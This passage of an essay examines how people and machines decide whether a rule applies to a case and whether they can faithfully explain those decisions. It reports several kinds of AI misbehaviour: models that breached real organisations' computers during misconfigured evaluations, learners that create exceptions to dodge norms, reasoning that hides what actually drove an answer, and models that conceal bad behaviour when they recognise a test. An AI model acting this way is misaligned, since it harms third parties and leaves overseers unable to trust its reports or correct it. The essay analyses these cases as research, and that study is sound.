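Reuss and colleagues cite Dehaene and Lionel Naccache for the view that some kinds of cognitive control require consciousness, and present the effect of their hidden letters as evidence against it. A supporter of the theory can reply that the students had consciously learnt the tasks and the letters, and that the letters moved their choices by less than four percentage points. But if the theory allows small unconscious effects on any kind of control, it is hard to say what result would refute it. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group that tested the theory against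 a rival using predictions fixed in advance, mostly failed to find the burst of brain activity that the theory predicted when a picture disappeared from view.

### Inference of both kinds

Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2008), in *The psychology of moral reasoning*, hold that all moral evaluations depend on inference, which can be of two kinds. In an intuition, a person is at least partly unconscious of the premises but conscious of the conclusion. In conscious reasoning, she is aware of both. They add that the step from premises to conclusion is largely unconscious in either case. People who contrast reasoning with intuition often overlook this and assume that they can watch themselves reason. The attendant may be aware of thinking "no vehicles" and "this is a vehicle", and then find that she has concluded "so it can't come in".

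They also deny that moral evaluation has a mechanism of its own. They don't think any simple test separates moral requirements from the rules of manners or table tennis. They think emotions and evaluations arise independently, so an onlooker may feel horror before, while or after she judges an act wrong.

Some of what Bucciarelli and her co-authors call unconscious inference may not be inference. They define inference as any systematic mental process that draws out or assesses what follows from premises "of some sort". This is so broad that recognising a scooter by its resemblance to a moped might count, if a memory can be a premise. By Stich's standard, many of an intuition's "premises" would not be beliefs. Bucciarelli and her co-authors could accept this, but their claim that intuitions are inferences would then be much less informative about how people reach their intuitions.

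A more interesting claim is that only conscious reasoning can hold intermediate results in working memory, the small store people use to keep a telephone number in mind. A puzzle illustrates this, because each step of its solution needs the result of the one before. Suppose that everyone is prejudiced against anyone who is prejudiced, and that Anne is prejudiced against Beth. Chuck must then be prejudiced against Di, although at first this doesn't seem to follow, since the puzzle gives no information about either of them. Anne is prejudiced, so everyone is prejudiced against her, including Di. That makes Di prejudiced, so everyone is prejudiced against her, including Chuck.

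This is a difficulty for Mikhail, whose conversions also have to build on one another. If unconscious processes can't hold intermediate results, people could not construct an act tree unconsciously. But people understand "the man the train hit died" without conscious effort, and to do so they have to hold "the man" in memory until they reach "died". So the brain must be able to store intermediate results outside awareness, at least for language. Mikhail can say that moral judgement has a similar store. Bucciarelli and her co-authors may still be right that people can't do this unconsciously with arbitrary premises, as they can consciously in the puzzle.

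Some evidence suggests that conscious resources affect moral judgement. Bucciarelli and her co-authors cite a study by Adam Moore, Brian Clark and Michael Kane, who found that people's working-memory capacity predicted their judgements about harming someone directly when the harm was inevitable. This would be surprising if unconscious steps alone produced those judgements. But people with more working-memory capacity may also read the stories more carefully, so the finding leaves open whether they use it to classify the act or to decide what to do about it.

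## How do machines settle which rule applies?

A computer can apply a rule without any awareness, as long as it has the minor premise. In early programs that reasoned with legislation, a person typed it in.

### A program for the British Nationality Act

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot and colleagues translated the Act into Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes down rules and the computer works out what follows from them. One rule, simplified, is that a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force and, at the time of their birth, a parent was a British citizen or settled in the country.

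To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards. It looks for a rule that would make him one, then tries to establish each of that rule's conditions, using further rules where it has them and asking the user where it doesn't.

This is very close to Wright's modus ponens model, with the user supplying the minor premise. It works well for dates and places of birth, which a certificate usually establishes, but less well for the term "settled". The Act defines this partly by whether someone is "ordinarily resident" in the country, so the program can replace one question with another, but the user still has to decide whether a mother who spends half of every year in Spain is ordinarily resident in Britain. People applying for naturalisation must also be "of good character", which is hard to turn into a list of facts.

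The Act itself supplies one minor premise. The law presumes that a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. A program can copy this by treating the condition as met whenever it can't prove the opposite. But it can do so only because Parliament had already decided what to presume about such babies.

Anne Gardner tried to write a program that could detect when a question of classification had no straightforward answer. Her book *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning* (1987) describes the program, which dealt with offer and acceptance, the law that determines when two people have made a contract. It worked on typical law exam problems, in which a buyer and a seller exchange telegrams and the student has to say whether they have a contract.

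The program had legal rules, common-sense rules about the meanings of words, and examples from past cases. Roughly, if a legal term applied under the common-sense rules and no example conflicted with that answer, the program treated the question as easy. If an example did conflict, or the program found no answer, it treated the question as hard and left it to a human lawyer.

Gardner in effect turned Hart's distinction between core and penumbra into a procedure. But the procedure can detect only doubts that arise from its rules and examples. The first electric scooter in a park might look like an easy case only because courts had not yet disagreed about one. Gardner also wrote the facts of each problem in a formal language, so a person had already chosen which details the program would consider.

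### Jack, Jill and the missing principles

Marcello Guarini did not use stated rules. *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006) takes up a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that people can think morally without principles and thought neural networks might help explain how. Guarini trained small networks on short descriptions of cases in which one person kills another or allows another to die, each with a motive or a consequence. For example, Jill might kill Jack in self-defence in one case and for money in another.

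Guarini trained the network to classify cases as acceptable or unacceptable using examples with the right answers attached, without giving it a principle such as "killing for money is wrong". It then gave plausible answers for most of the new cases he tried. He concluded that some non-trivial moral classification may be possible without consulting principles.

Guarini was more doubtful about reclassification, in which somebody changes her mind about a case. Suppose a woman approves of one killing and condemns another, and a friend points out that they differ only in who stood to inherit. She has to decide whether that difference matters. If she decides it doesn't, she must change one of her verdicts, and probably her verdicts on other cases too. He argued that principles explain this process best.

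His argument is plausible, though the principles need only be contributory, such as "an inheritance makes no difference". It also applies more to how people revise their judgements than to what networks can do, since a larger network might learn to compare cases too. The bigger limitation here is that the descriptions already contained words such as "kills". Someone had classified the act before the network received the description, so the network only had to learn which combinations of labels to mark as unacceptable.

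### The fire at Hobbs Café

Large language models seem to remove this limitation, because they can take in a situation described in ordinary words. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, used such models to control characters in a simulated town and studied when the characters would break traffic rules. PAVE stands for the four stages of each decision:

1. Perception: the model records whether an officer is nearby, what other characters are doing, and any hazards, with their distance and severity.
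2. Assessment: it gives five separate scores from 1 to 100. These are for the risk of being caught, how far others are complying, how strongly others think one ought to comply, the benefit of breaking the rule, and the legitimacy of breaking it.
3. Verdict: if legitimacy is below the character's personal threshold, the character must comply, whatever the other scores are. Otherwise the model weighs the other four.
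4. Emulation: the character acts, and others nearby can see what it does.

Breaking a rule is legitimate only if obeying it would cause real harm, the violation is as small as possible, and no lawful action would achieve the same result. Carlos Cooper, one of the more cautious characters, has a legitimacy threshold of 65 for breaking a rule. While he chats in Hobbs Café, the legitimacy of walking the wrong way up Main Street is 8. When a fire starts two tiles away, it rises to 91, which is above his threshold, so he walks the wrong way up the street.

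With GPT-4o as the model, characters fleeing the fire chose to break the relevant traffic rules 81% of the time and unrelated rules 2% of the time. In another scenario, characters who were late for a meeting saw two people cross against a red light. Characters with the full version of PAVE followed the pair 4% of the time, compared with 58% for those without PAVE and 39% for those with PAVE but no legitimacy threshold.

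PAVE seems to be given the relevant rule rather than finding it. Most of the prompts that ask for a score have a slot marked "relevant rule", which already contains something like "stop at red light". Yehia and colleagues write in their overview that characters observe the rule in force, but the perception stage's output has no place for a rule, and they describe no step for choosing one. They wrote the seven rules by hand, and each named street has its own subset of them, so the rule supplied probably depends largely on the street.

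The characters get help recognising an emergency too. The simulator reports the fire with a severity of 95. The prompt for scoring legitimacy includes worked examples, in which a nearby fire gets 92 and being short of time gets 12, and an explicit statement that time pressure doesn't make a violation necessary. So the experiment shows that language models can follow this guidance, and that a threshold helps stop other pressures from overriding it. It is much weaker evidence that they would recognise an emergency nobody had mentioned, such as a man choking quietly at the next table.

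Separate scores should make a decision easier to inspect, but only if each score measures what its name suggests. One of the five scores is supposed to be the share of nearby characters who are obeying the rule. In a printed example, Carlos watches two people jaywalk, and this score rises from 50 to 75 when it should have fallen.

### Exceptions and exceptions to exceptions

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) focuses on whether a known norm applies in the circumstances. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. In Alcaraz's design, a separate component supervises the program, using arguments from several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police.

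An argument can defeat a norm, and a second argument can defeat the first. In the park, the fact that a vehicle is an ambulance might defeat the prohibition, and the fact that its crew are only looking for somewhere to have lunch might restore it. This representation is useful because anyone can see which consideration decided the matter. But the arguments start from facts about the situation, and designers often have to write the norms by hand. To reduce this work, Alcaraz developed an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons why a norm does or doesn't apply.

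He also describes a related system, proposed by Neufeld, in which each state of the environment comes with a set of labels. The system uses "constitutive norms" to work out from the labels whether the learner has broken a rule. A constitutive norm is an explicit rule for classifying one thing as another, such as an electric scooter as a vehicle. As Kant would have pointed out, this norm is useful only once something has labelled the object at the gate an electric scooter.

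Writing exceptions into a system creates another problem, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. A learner may find that it can avoid a norm by creating the conditions for an exception. A human driver could do the same by wrapping a healthy friend in bandages and telling the attendant that he was taking her to hospital. The attendant might suspect a trick, but a learner trained only to maximise reward has no incentive to distinguish an exception it created from a real one.

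All these designs also depend on how their designers chose to describe the world. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, explain that a reinforcement learner typically receives a description of its situation as a set of variables. They argue that any sensible account of a moral decision must separate relevant features, such as people dying because they have no doctor, from irrelevant ones, such as the doctors' average height. If the designers left out the variable for dying people, the learner could not respond to those deaths directly, however long it trained.

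### Working out a rule by watching

A newcomer to a community may not know its rules, and several researchers have tried to make machines that can work them out. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method that compares what people do with what they could have done. If people travelling from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, an observer can infer that a rule might forbid it. In the basic version, a single traveller who goes through London is enough to reject that inference, so the researchers extended the method to allow for people who break rules.

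Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, use probabilities. Their simulated characters collect apples, and a newcomer assumes that most of the others are following the same norms. Each time it sees someone act, it revises its belief in each possible norm:

P(norm | action) = P(action | norm) × P(norm) / P(action)

Suppose the newcomer initially sees a 5% chance that a norm forbids taking apples from other people's land. It then sees someone walk past such an apple without taking it. If people would do this 90% of the time with the norm and 30% of the time without it (these numbers are invented), the probability of the norm rises to about 14%. After three such observations, it is about 59%.

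This explains how a machine could learn a rule without anyone stating it or breaking it. However, Oren and Meneguzzi's observer has a library of plans people might follow, and Oldenburg and Tan give their characters terms for things such as apples and foreign territory. The characters have to discover which combination of these the community forbids, but they don't have to learn how to tell that land belongs to someone else.

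Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, gave current language models a similar task. A model controls a newcomer in a small simulated place, such as a café, where everyone follows a norm that the model hasn't been told. The researchers made up 50 arbitrary norms so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about manners. One kind of norm forbids using a certain door, and another requires people to queue in a zigzag. Whenever someone breaks the norm, a red cross appears on that character for one step.

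The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, then must finish new tasks without breaking it. The shortest route in each test breaks the norm, so a model that ignored it and took that route would fail.

| Participant | Tests completed with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| People, best performance on each norm | 88% |

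The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two results shows that most of its failures came from not finding the right norm. Once it had the norm, it could nearly always recognise which moves the norm ruled out. But NormGym gives the model a symbolic description of the scene as well as a picture, which makes recognition easier than it would be in a real café.

The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts. An average person may have done considerably worse.

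Li and colleagues found that models sometimes corrected themselves after getting a red cross, but learned little from what happened to others. This is a problem of classification as well as attention. A character who gets a red cross may have just entered by a particular door, in a shirt of a particular colour, while somebody else was waiting. The model has to work out which of these details the community objected to. People face the same difficulty when a room falls silent after something they did.

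### Four koi and three

Outside such simulations, a model doesn't receive a list of the objects in the room. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that accept images can tell when a picture shows a breach of a local norm. In one pair of pictures, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with koi, with four fish in one picture and three in the other. Four is an unlucky number for a gift because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death.

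The full test has 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries, checked by annotators from each country. A model must classify the behaviour in each picture as culturally significant, offensive or neutral, and it scores only if it gets both pictures in a pair right. Random guessing would get about 11% of pairs right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 22.7%. More recent models may do better.

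When Yerukola and colleagues then replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3%. The models still failed on more than half the pairs, so the researchers conclude that reasoning about norms is harder for them than seeing. That seems fair, but whoever writes "a plate with four koi" has already done some of the reasoning by picking out the number of fish from everything else in the picture. The models did worse with both the description and the picture than with the description alone, which suggests that the other details in the picture made the task harder.

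*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 1,853 questions about videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. In one, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The model had to choose the most appropriate of five actions, and then the best justification for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model at the time, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The researchers attributed over 70% of errors to reasoning about norms and under a quarter to perception, based on the models' written reasoning in 100 cases. That reasoning may not reveal what produced the answers.

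In EgoNormia, replacing video with written descriptions lowered GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 21.0%, whereas in NormViz written descriptions raised it from 16.3% to 37.2%. One explanation is that another model wrote the EgoNormia descriptions and had to summarise a whole scene with no indication of what would matter, so it probably left out details such as how people were standing or where they were looking.

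GPT-4o's results also vary widely between tests. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), which used only five norms, it judged 92.5% of images correctly. Recognising a breach appears to be much easier when there are few norms to consider.

EgoNormia's answers are also debatable. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asked people to review them and found frequent disagreement. For a video of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer was to rake up the clippings, though the person was still mowing. Two people had to approve every EgoNormia question, so the test favours questions on which people agree, which may partly explain the high human score.

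In NoRA, models have to propose actions themselves and link each one to visible facts and to reasons. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models tested, with 0.385 out of 1. Models were generally better at listing relevant facts than at finding all the reasonable actions. When three people each proposed one action for 30 clips, their proposals matched the reference answers less well (0.257) than most models' did on the full set. Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison, but the result suggests that the score measures agreement with a particular set of annotators and that a low score needn't mean bad judgement.

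### Rules and judgement in developers' guidance

Companies that train language models publish documents explaining how the models should behave, but they can't write a rule for every situation either. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder to argue a model out of, so it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious matters, such as helping people to make biological weapons. For most other things, it explains what is at stake and leaves the model to weigh the considerations.

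The absolute prohibitions are meant for flagrant cases, where the model knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. Anthropic leaves less clear cases to the model's overall judgement. This resembles Hart's picture of a firm rule for the core and discretion in the penumbra. But the model has to judge whether a case is flagrant before it can choose between the prohibition and its overall judgement. Somebody who wants help with a weapon will try to disguise the request as chemistry homework, and if he succeeds, the model won't apply the prohibition, however firmly it holds to it.

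OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 editions, gives more of a procedure. It ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own basic rules first, then those of a company building a product, then the user's. The model should collect every instruction that might be relevant, then discard any that conflict with a higher-ranking one or that a later instruction has replaced. An instruction can conflict with the purpose of a higher one as well as with its wording, which fits Fuller's view that rules should be read in light of their purpose.

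This helps a good deal with priority, where the ambulance driver had trouble, but less with the earlier steps, because the model still has to recognise which instructions might be relevant and what their purposes are. OpenAI illustrates its principles with sample conversations, and Anthropic explains its reasons at length. Both methods are closer to training an attendant than to giving her a definition of "vehicle".

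### When the targets were real

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Whether a model may break into a computer depends almost entirely on the situation. In a test of hacking skills, evaluators ask the model to break into computers they have set up for the test, which harms nobody, but doing the same to a stranger's computer is an intrusion. A model could accept the rule against intrusion without exception and still break it if it mistook a real company's computer for part of the test.

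A breach alone doesn't show that this is what happened. The model might instead have classified the computer as real and carried on because it gave more weight to finishing the task than to the rule. Latané and Darley's smoke experiment left a similar doubt about the students who stayed in their seats. The two failures call for different remedies. A model that misclassifies its surroundings needs better evidence about where it is, or more caution when it is uncertain, while one that classifies them correctly and goes ahead needs to give the rule more weight.

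Misconfiguration also means that some of the fault lies with the people who set up the test. If a user types the wrong date of birth into the nationality program, it will give the wrong answer about Peter, but nobody would blame the program, because it can't check what the user enters. A language model with network access can look for signs that a computer belongs to somebody else. The more a machine can find out for itself, the less its designers can assume that a mistaken minor premise was entirely their fault.

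## Can a judge, human or machine, say how a case was classified?

An investigator who wants to know why a model broke into a stranger's computer can ask it. If the model answers that it had permission to attack the computers in the test, the investigator learns the rule, but not whether the model thought this computer was part of the test, or why it thought so. Similarly, the boy who wants to know why his scooter counts as a vehicle doesn't find out if the park attendant tells him only that the by-law forbids vehicles.

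This suggests a general argument about how people and machines explain their judgements:

1. To explain why someone judged a case as she did, we have to explain both which rule she applied and why she took the case to fall under it.
2. People and machines can often cite the rule.
3. They often classify the case by steps that they can't report.
4. So the explanations they give are often incomplete.

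The second premise holds for public rules such as by-laws, which an attendant or a language model can quote. It is weaker for moral rules, because most people in Cushman, Young and Hauser's study couldn't state the intention principle their judgements seemed to follow.

The first premise needs narrowing, because no explanation lists every cause. If the attendant stopped the scooter because it had a motor, saying so is an adequate explanation, even though she doesn't know how her visual system recognised the motor. She leaves out something important only if another feature, such as the boy's accent, also affected her decision. The argument should therefore be about whether people and machines can name the features that affected their decisions, which is much easier to test than whether they can describe every step in between.

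### Why not settle for a justification?

A judge might reply that nobody needs to know what caused her decision. Her written opinion gives the legal grounds for the result, and other lawyers can check those grounds without knowing what went through her head. In 1929 the American judge Joseph Hutcheson freely admitted that he waited for a hunch and looked for the legal grounds afterwards. If the grounds are good, the hunch doesn't seem to matter. Similarly, "it has a motor" may justify turning the scooter away even if the attendant wasn't thinking about the motor.

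The reply seems right if the question is whether the scooter is a vehicle. Wright's basic cases also support it, because a judgement that rests on no further premise hasn't left one out.

But the boy may be asking because he suspects that she stops scooters only when teenagers ride them. The midwife's scooter also has a motor, so if the attendant waved it through, "it has a motor" is true and relevant but doesn't explain why she treated the two riders differently. To check her for bias, or to predict what she will do tomorrow, we need a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that produced the judgement. A good justification can even make that explanation harder to get, because people tend to stop asking once they have heard a sensible reason.

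### Detergent and job applicants

The experiment with the identical stockings is one of many in which people gave sensible reasons that seem to have been wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes it and several others. In one of these, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of the answers the researchers were hoping for, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had said "Tide", they almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

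In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, people read a file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, had excellent academic results and had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then said how each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted how such facts would influence them. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

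| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with the real effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Both the readers and the outsiders were right about what influenced the readers' judgements of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a judgement of that kind, rather than by looking inward, and that they are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

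Nisbett and Wilson expect people to explain themselves accurately wherever their culture supplies an explicit rule, as when a driver says that she stopped because the light was changing. An attendant who turns away an ordinary car should be able to explain herself just as accurately. Her decision about the scooter is harder to explain, because the by-law mentions vehicles without listing the features that make something a vehicle. She may say "it has a motor" because a motor is the sort of feature that makes something a vehicle, even if she classified the scooter by its speed or its rider.

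How often this happens is much less clear. The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admit that their own guesses about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. About half of the students who gave an answer like "Tide" would have given it without the word pairs, so for many of them "it's the best-known detergent" may have been true. Each correlation in the table rests on only five facts. Critics argued that the job-applicant study used the wrong statistical tests, and when they reanalysed it, they found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson say that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate, for instance if somebody interrupted them in the middle of a judgement.

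### Arguing for the opposite

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found a way to be sure that an explanation was false. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

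The researchers then asked each person to read out three of the statements and explain the ratings. By then, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, uncovering a new version underneath. Two of the three statements were now the opposite of what the person had rated, but the ratings beside them hadn't changed. Someone who had strongly opposed monitoring email now appeared to be strongly in favour of it.

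People noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed issues at once, usually thinking they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. The totals rise to 44% and 50% when they include reversals where people claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. (For principles, the figure for these later claims is slightly lower in the paper's text than in its table.) 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when they had given the statement the highest or lowest possible rating.

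Many of them also argued for their new position. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their real view at least once. This is confabulation, which means sincerely explaining one's own judgement without reporting what produced it. These participants can't have been reporting their reasons for a judgement they had never made.

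Psychologists call the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another "choice blindness". In the first experiment on it, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain why they had chosen the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, they failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. People seem to notice swaps of their moral opinions more often than swaps of faces, but they still miss some.

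The survey shows that a fluent, coherent and sincere explanation can be wholly invented, but not that people invent explanations of judgements they really made. A participant who found a 9 in her own handwriting beside a statement had good evidence that she had agreed with it. Defending an opinion on a public question, where most participants had probably heard arguments for both sides, is also a different task from classifying a particular case. A closer test would be to convince the attendant that she had let through a scooter she had stopped, and ask her what had made it acceptable.

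### The reasoning a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have used methods similar to Nisbett and Wilson's to test whether it is one.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews some of these tests. In one, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually gave that answer, and often would have answered differently without the hint, but their explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the hint's influence. In another, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written solution looked like ordinary working, but an analysis of its internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from 4 to choose an intermediate value that would produce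 that answer. Some of the review's other examples come from very old models, such as GPT-3.5.

Planted hints are also unusual in ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead uses experiments that change parts of more ordinary prompts to find out what affects a model's behaviour. It describes cases in which the chain of thought makes no false claim about what caused the choice but omits an important part of the decision. In one case, the model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and nothing in the reasoning showed this. The attendant would be making a similar omission if she mentioned the motor but not the boy's accent.

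*Position* (2026) sets out a direct test of whether reasoning is faithful. Researchers change the factors cited as decisive in the model's reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. We could test the attendant the same way by sending her a scooter without a motor. Passing would show that her explanation predicts what she does, but not that she had any inner access to the cause. The readers of the job application would have passed this test on their judgements of intelligence and failed it on likeability. An explanation that predicts the attendant's decisions is probably good enough for somebody who mainly wants to know how the next rider will fare.

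*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at 71 cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as those from cases where the answers agreed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. The similarity suggests that the written steps often didn't determine the conclusion. But some models contributed very few cases (DeepSeek R1 had three), and two arguments can share most of their wording and still differ at the step that decides the answer.

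The experiment closest to classification is in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2 had to judge whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, and only about 14% of its written steps were necessary to its answer. When the researchers told it to explain why each step was needed, it wrote more steps, but the proportion that were necessary barely rose, to 15%.

This result is better evidence that the model didn't need its reasoning than that the reasons it gave were false. The task was easy, and the model may have recognised the tone straight away. A person who had to write a dozen steps showing that a car is a vehicle would probably do no better. A step can also be unnecessary because another one supports the same answer, as when either the wheels or the motor would have been enough.

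OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by watching the model, including its written reasoning.

### Spanish, French and the end of the line

If a model's account of itself is unreliable, researchers can try to examine its internal activity directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues describe a method for this, which they tested mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculate a pattern of internal activity that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They can then see which patterns are active while the model works, and swap one for another. They compare the active patterns to the workspace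 of global workspace theory because the model can report them and reason with them.

In one experiment, a model was given a Spanish passage that never named the language. The researchers swapped the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

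So the model's report followed one representation of the language, while its writing depended on something else. The researchers caused this mismatch by intervening on the model, and without the intervention the reportable label was correct. The experiment shows that what a model reports can differ from what guides its behaviour, but not how often this happens.

A second experiment found a gap without using a swap. The model had to continue a text whose lines were all about the same length, and it broke its own lines in roughly the right place. It must have kept track of the length, yet no number appeared among the active word patterns. When the researchers asked how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. Like the driver deep in conversation, the model could report what it was responding to, but only when asked.

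Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten most active patterns at each point in a text. The model became much worse at questions that required it to work out an unstated intermediate fact, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, and whether a sentence was grammatical, about as well as before. This fits the DeepSeek result rather well. For simple classifications, a model may not need anything it could put into words, either in its written output or internally.

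The method looks promising for the investigator with the broken-into computer. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes became active when a model recognised that it was in a test, and that removing them could bring out bad behaviour the model had otherwise concealed. The investigator could check whether the same words were active when the model attacked a real company. If they were, and removing them made the model call off the attack, that would be good evidence that it had misclassified its target.

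She would learn much less from finding nothing, because the line-length experiment shows that a model can use a property without any corresponding word becoming active. The basic method also covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure incompletely.

### The robot that couldn't afford the watch

Another approach is to build a machine whose explanations come from the same rules and calculations as its decisions. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot shopping for somebody who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. It has a rule against leaving the shop with anything it hasn't bought, and a less important rule to leave with as many of the items as possible. It buys the glasses and leaves.

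Suppose the robot's owner asks why it didn't bring everything. The robot works out a way it could have done so, such as buying the watch and walking off with the glasses. It compares the rules this would have broken with the rules it did break, and replies that leaving with unpaid-for glasses is worse than leaving without the watch. The explanation is faithful because that ranking determined what the robot did. When Kasenberg and colleagues compared such explanations with simpler answers, people found the robot more intelligible and trusted it more to obey norms in a principled way.

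However, the robot never has to decide what counts as buying, because its programmers gave it the term "bought" and the conditions under which it is true. If it paid at a till that then cancelled the payment, it could tell its owner which rule forbids taking unbought goods, but not why it classified these goods as bought. A designer could have a language model classify the goods and leave the ranking of rules to explicit logic. The owner would then get a faithful account of the ranking, but the classification may be as hard to explain as the attendant's.

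### Should we ask more of a machine?

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms often apply a double standard. We let a human judge explain a decision by what she believed and wanted, without asking for an account of her neurons, and they think we should generally accept explanations at that level from machines too. They suspect that people demand more from machines because human decisions seem more transparent than they are.

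The experiments on stockings and moral surveys support that suspicion. But if people and machines are both bad at explaining themselves, we could trust people's explanations less instead of settling for the human standard. Many courts and employers already try to do this, for example by checking decisions for patterns that no individual explanation would reveal.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that some situations, for example in automated transport, call for more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. One reason to agree is that human mistakes are familiar. If a driver says the sun was in her eyes and she didn't see the cyclist, other people know roughly when that will happen again. If a car's software took the cyclist for a plastic bag, nobody can tell from that description which other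 cyclists are in danger, and the same software may be driving thousands of other cars.

Uwe Peters (2022) gives a different argument in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*. He points out that people often go on to act in line with the reasons they give. Once the attendant has told the boy that she stopped him because of the motor, she will feel some pressure to stop the next motor scooter too. Her explanation may then become a better guide to her conduct than it was when she gave it. Peters thinks explanations from AI explanation systems lack this effect on later behaviour, so they may mislead people who expect it.

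The moral survey fits his view. Hall and colleagues speculate that some of the reversed opinions might have lasted if they hadn't told people about the trick. So even a confabulated reason might regulate what someone does later. This would make people more predictable, but it wouldn't make the original explanation more faithful.

Some newer work on machines narrows the difference. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. *Position* similarly suggests training models so that what they do matches the reasons they give. In both cases, though, the developers connect the reasons with the conduct during training. A model that gives the boy a reason today won't normally treat it as binding tomorrow, and it won't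 have access to that reason unless it has some record of the conversation.

Zerilli and colleagues seem right that nobody should reject a machine's decision just because its inner workings are complicated. But it is reasonable to ask for more evidence about how a machine classified a case, because researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times and change one feature each time. They can't do that with the attendant, because the attendant would remember the boy.

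### Blame for what nobody noticed

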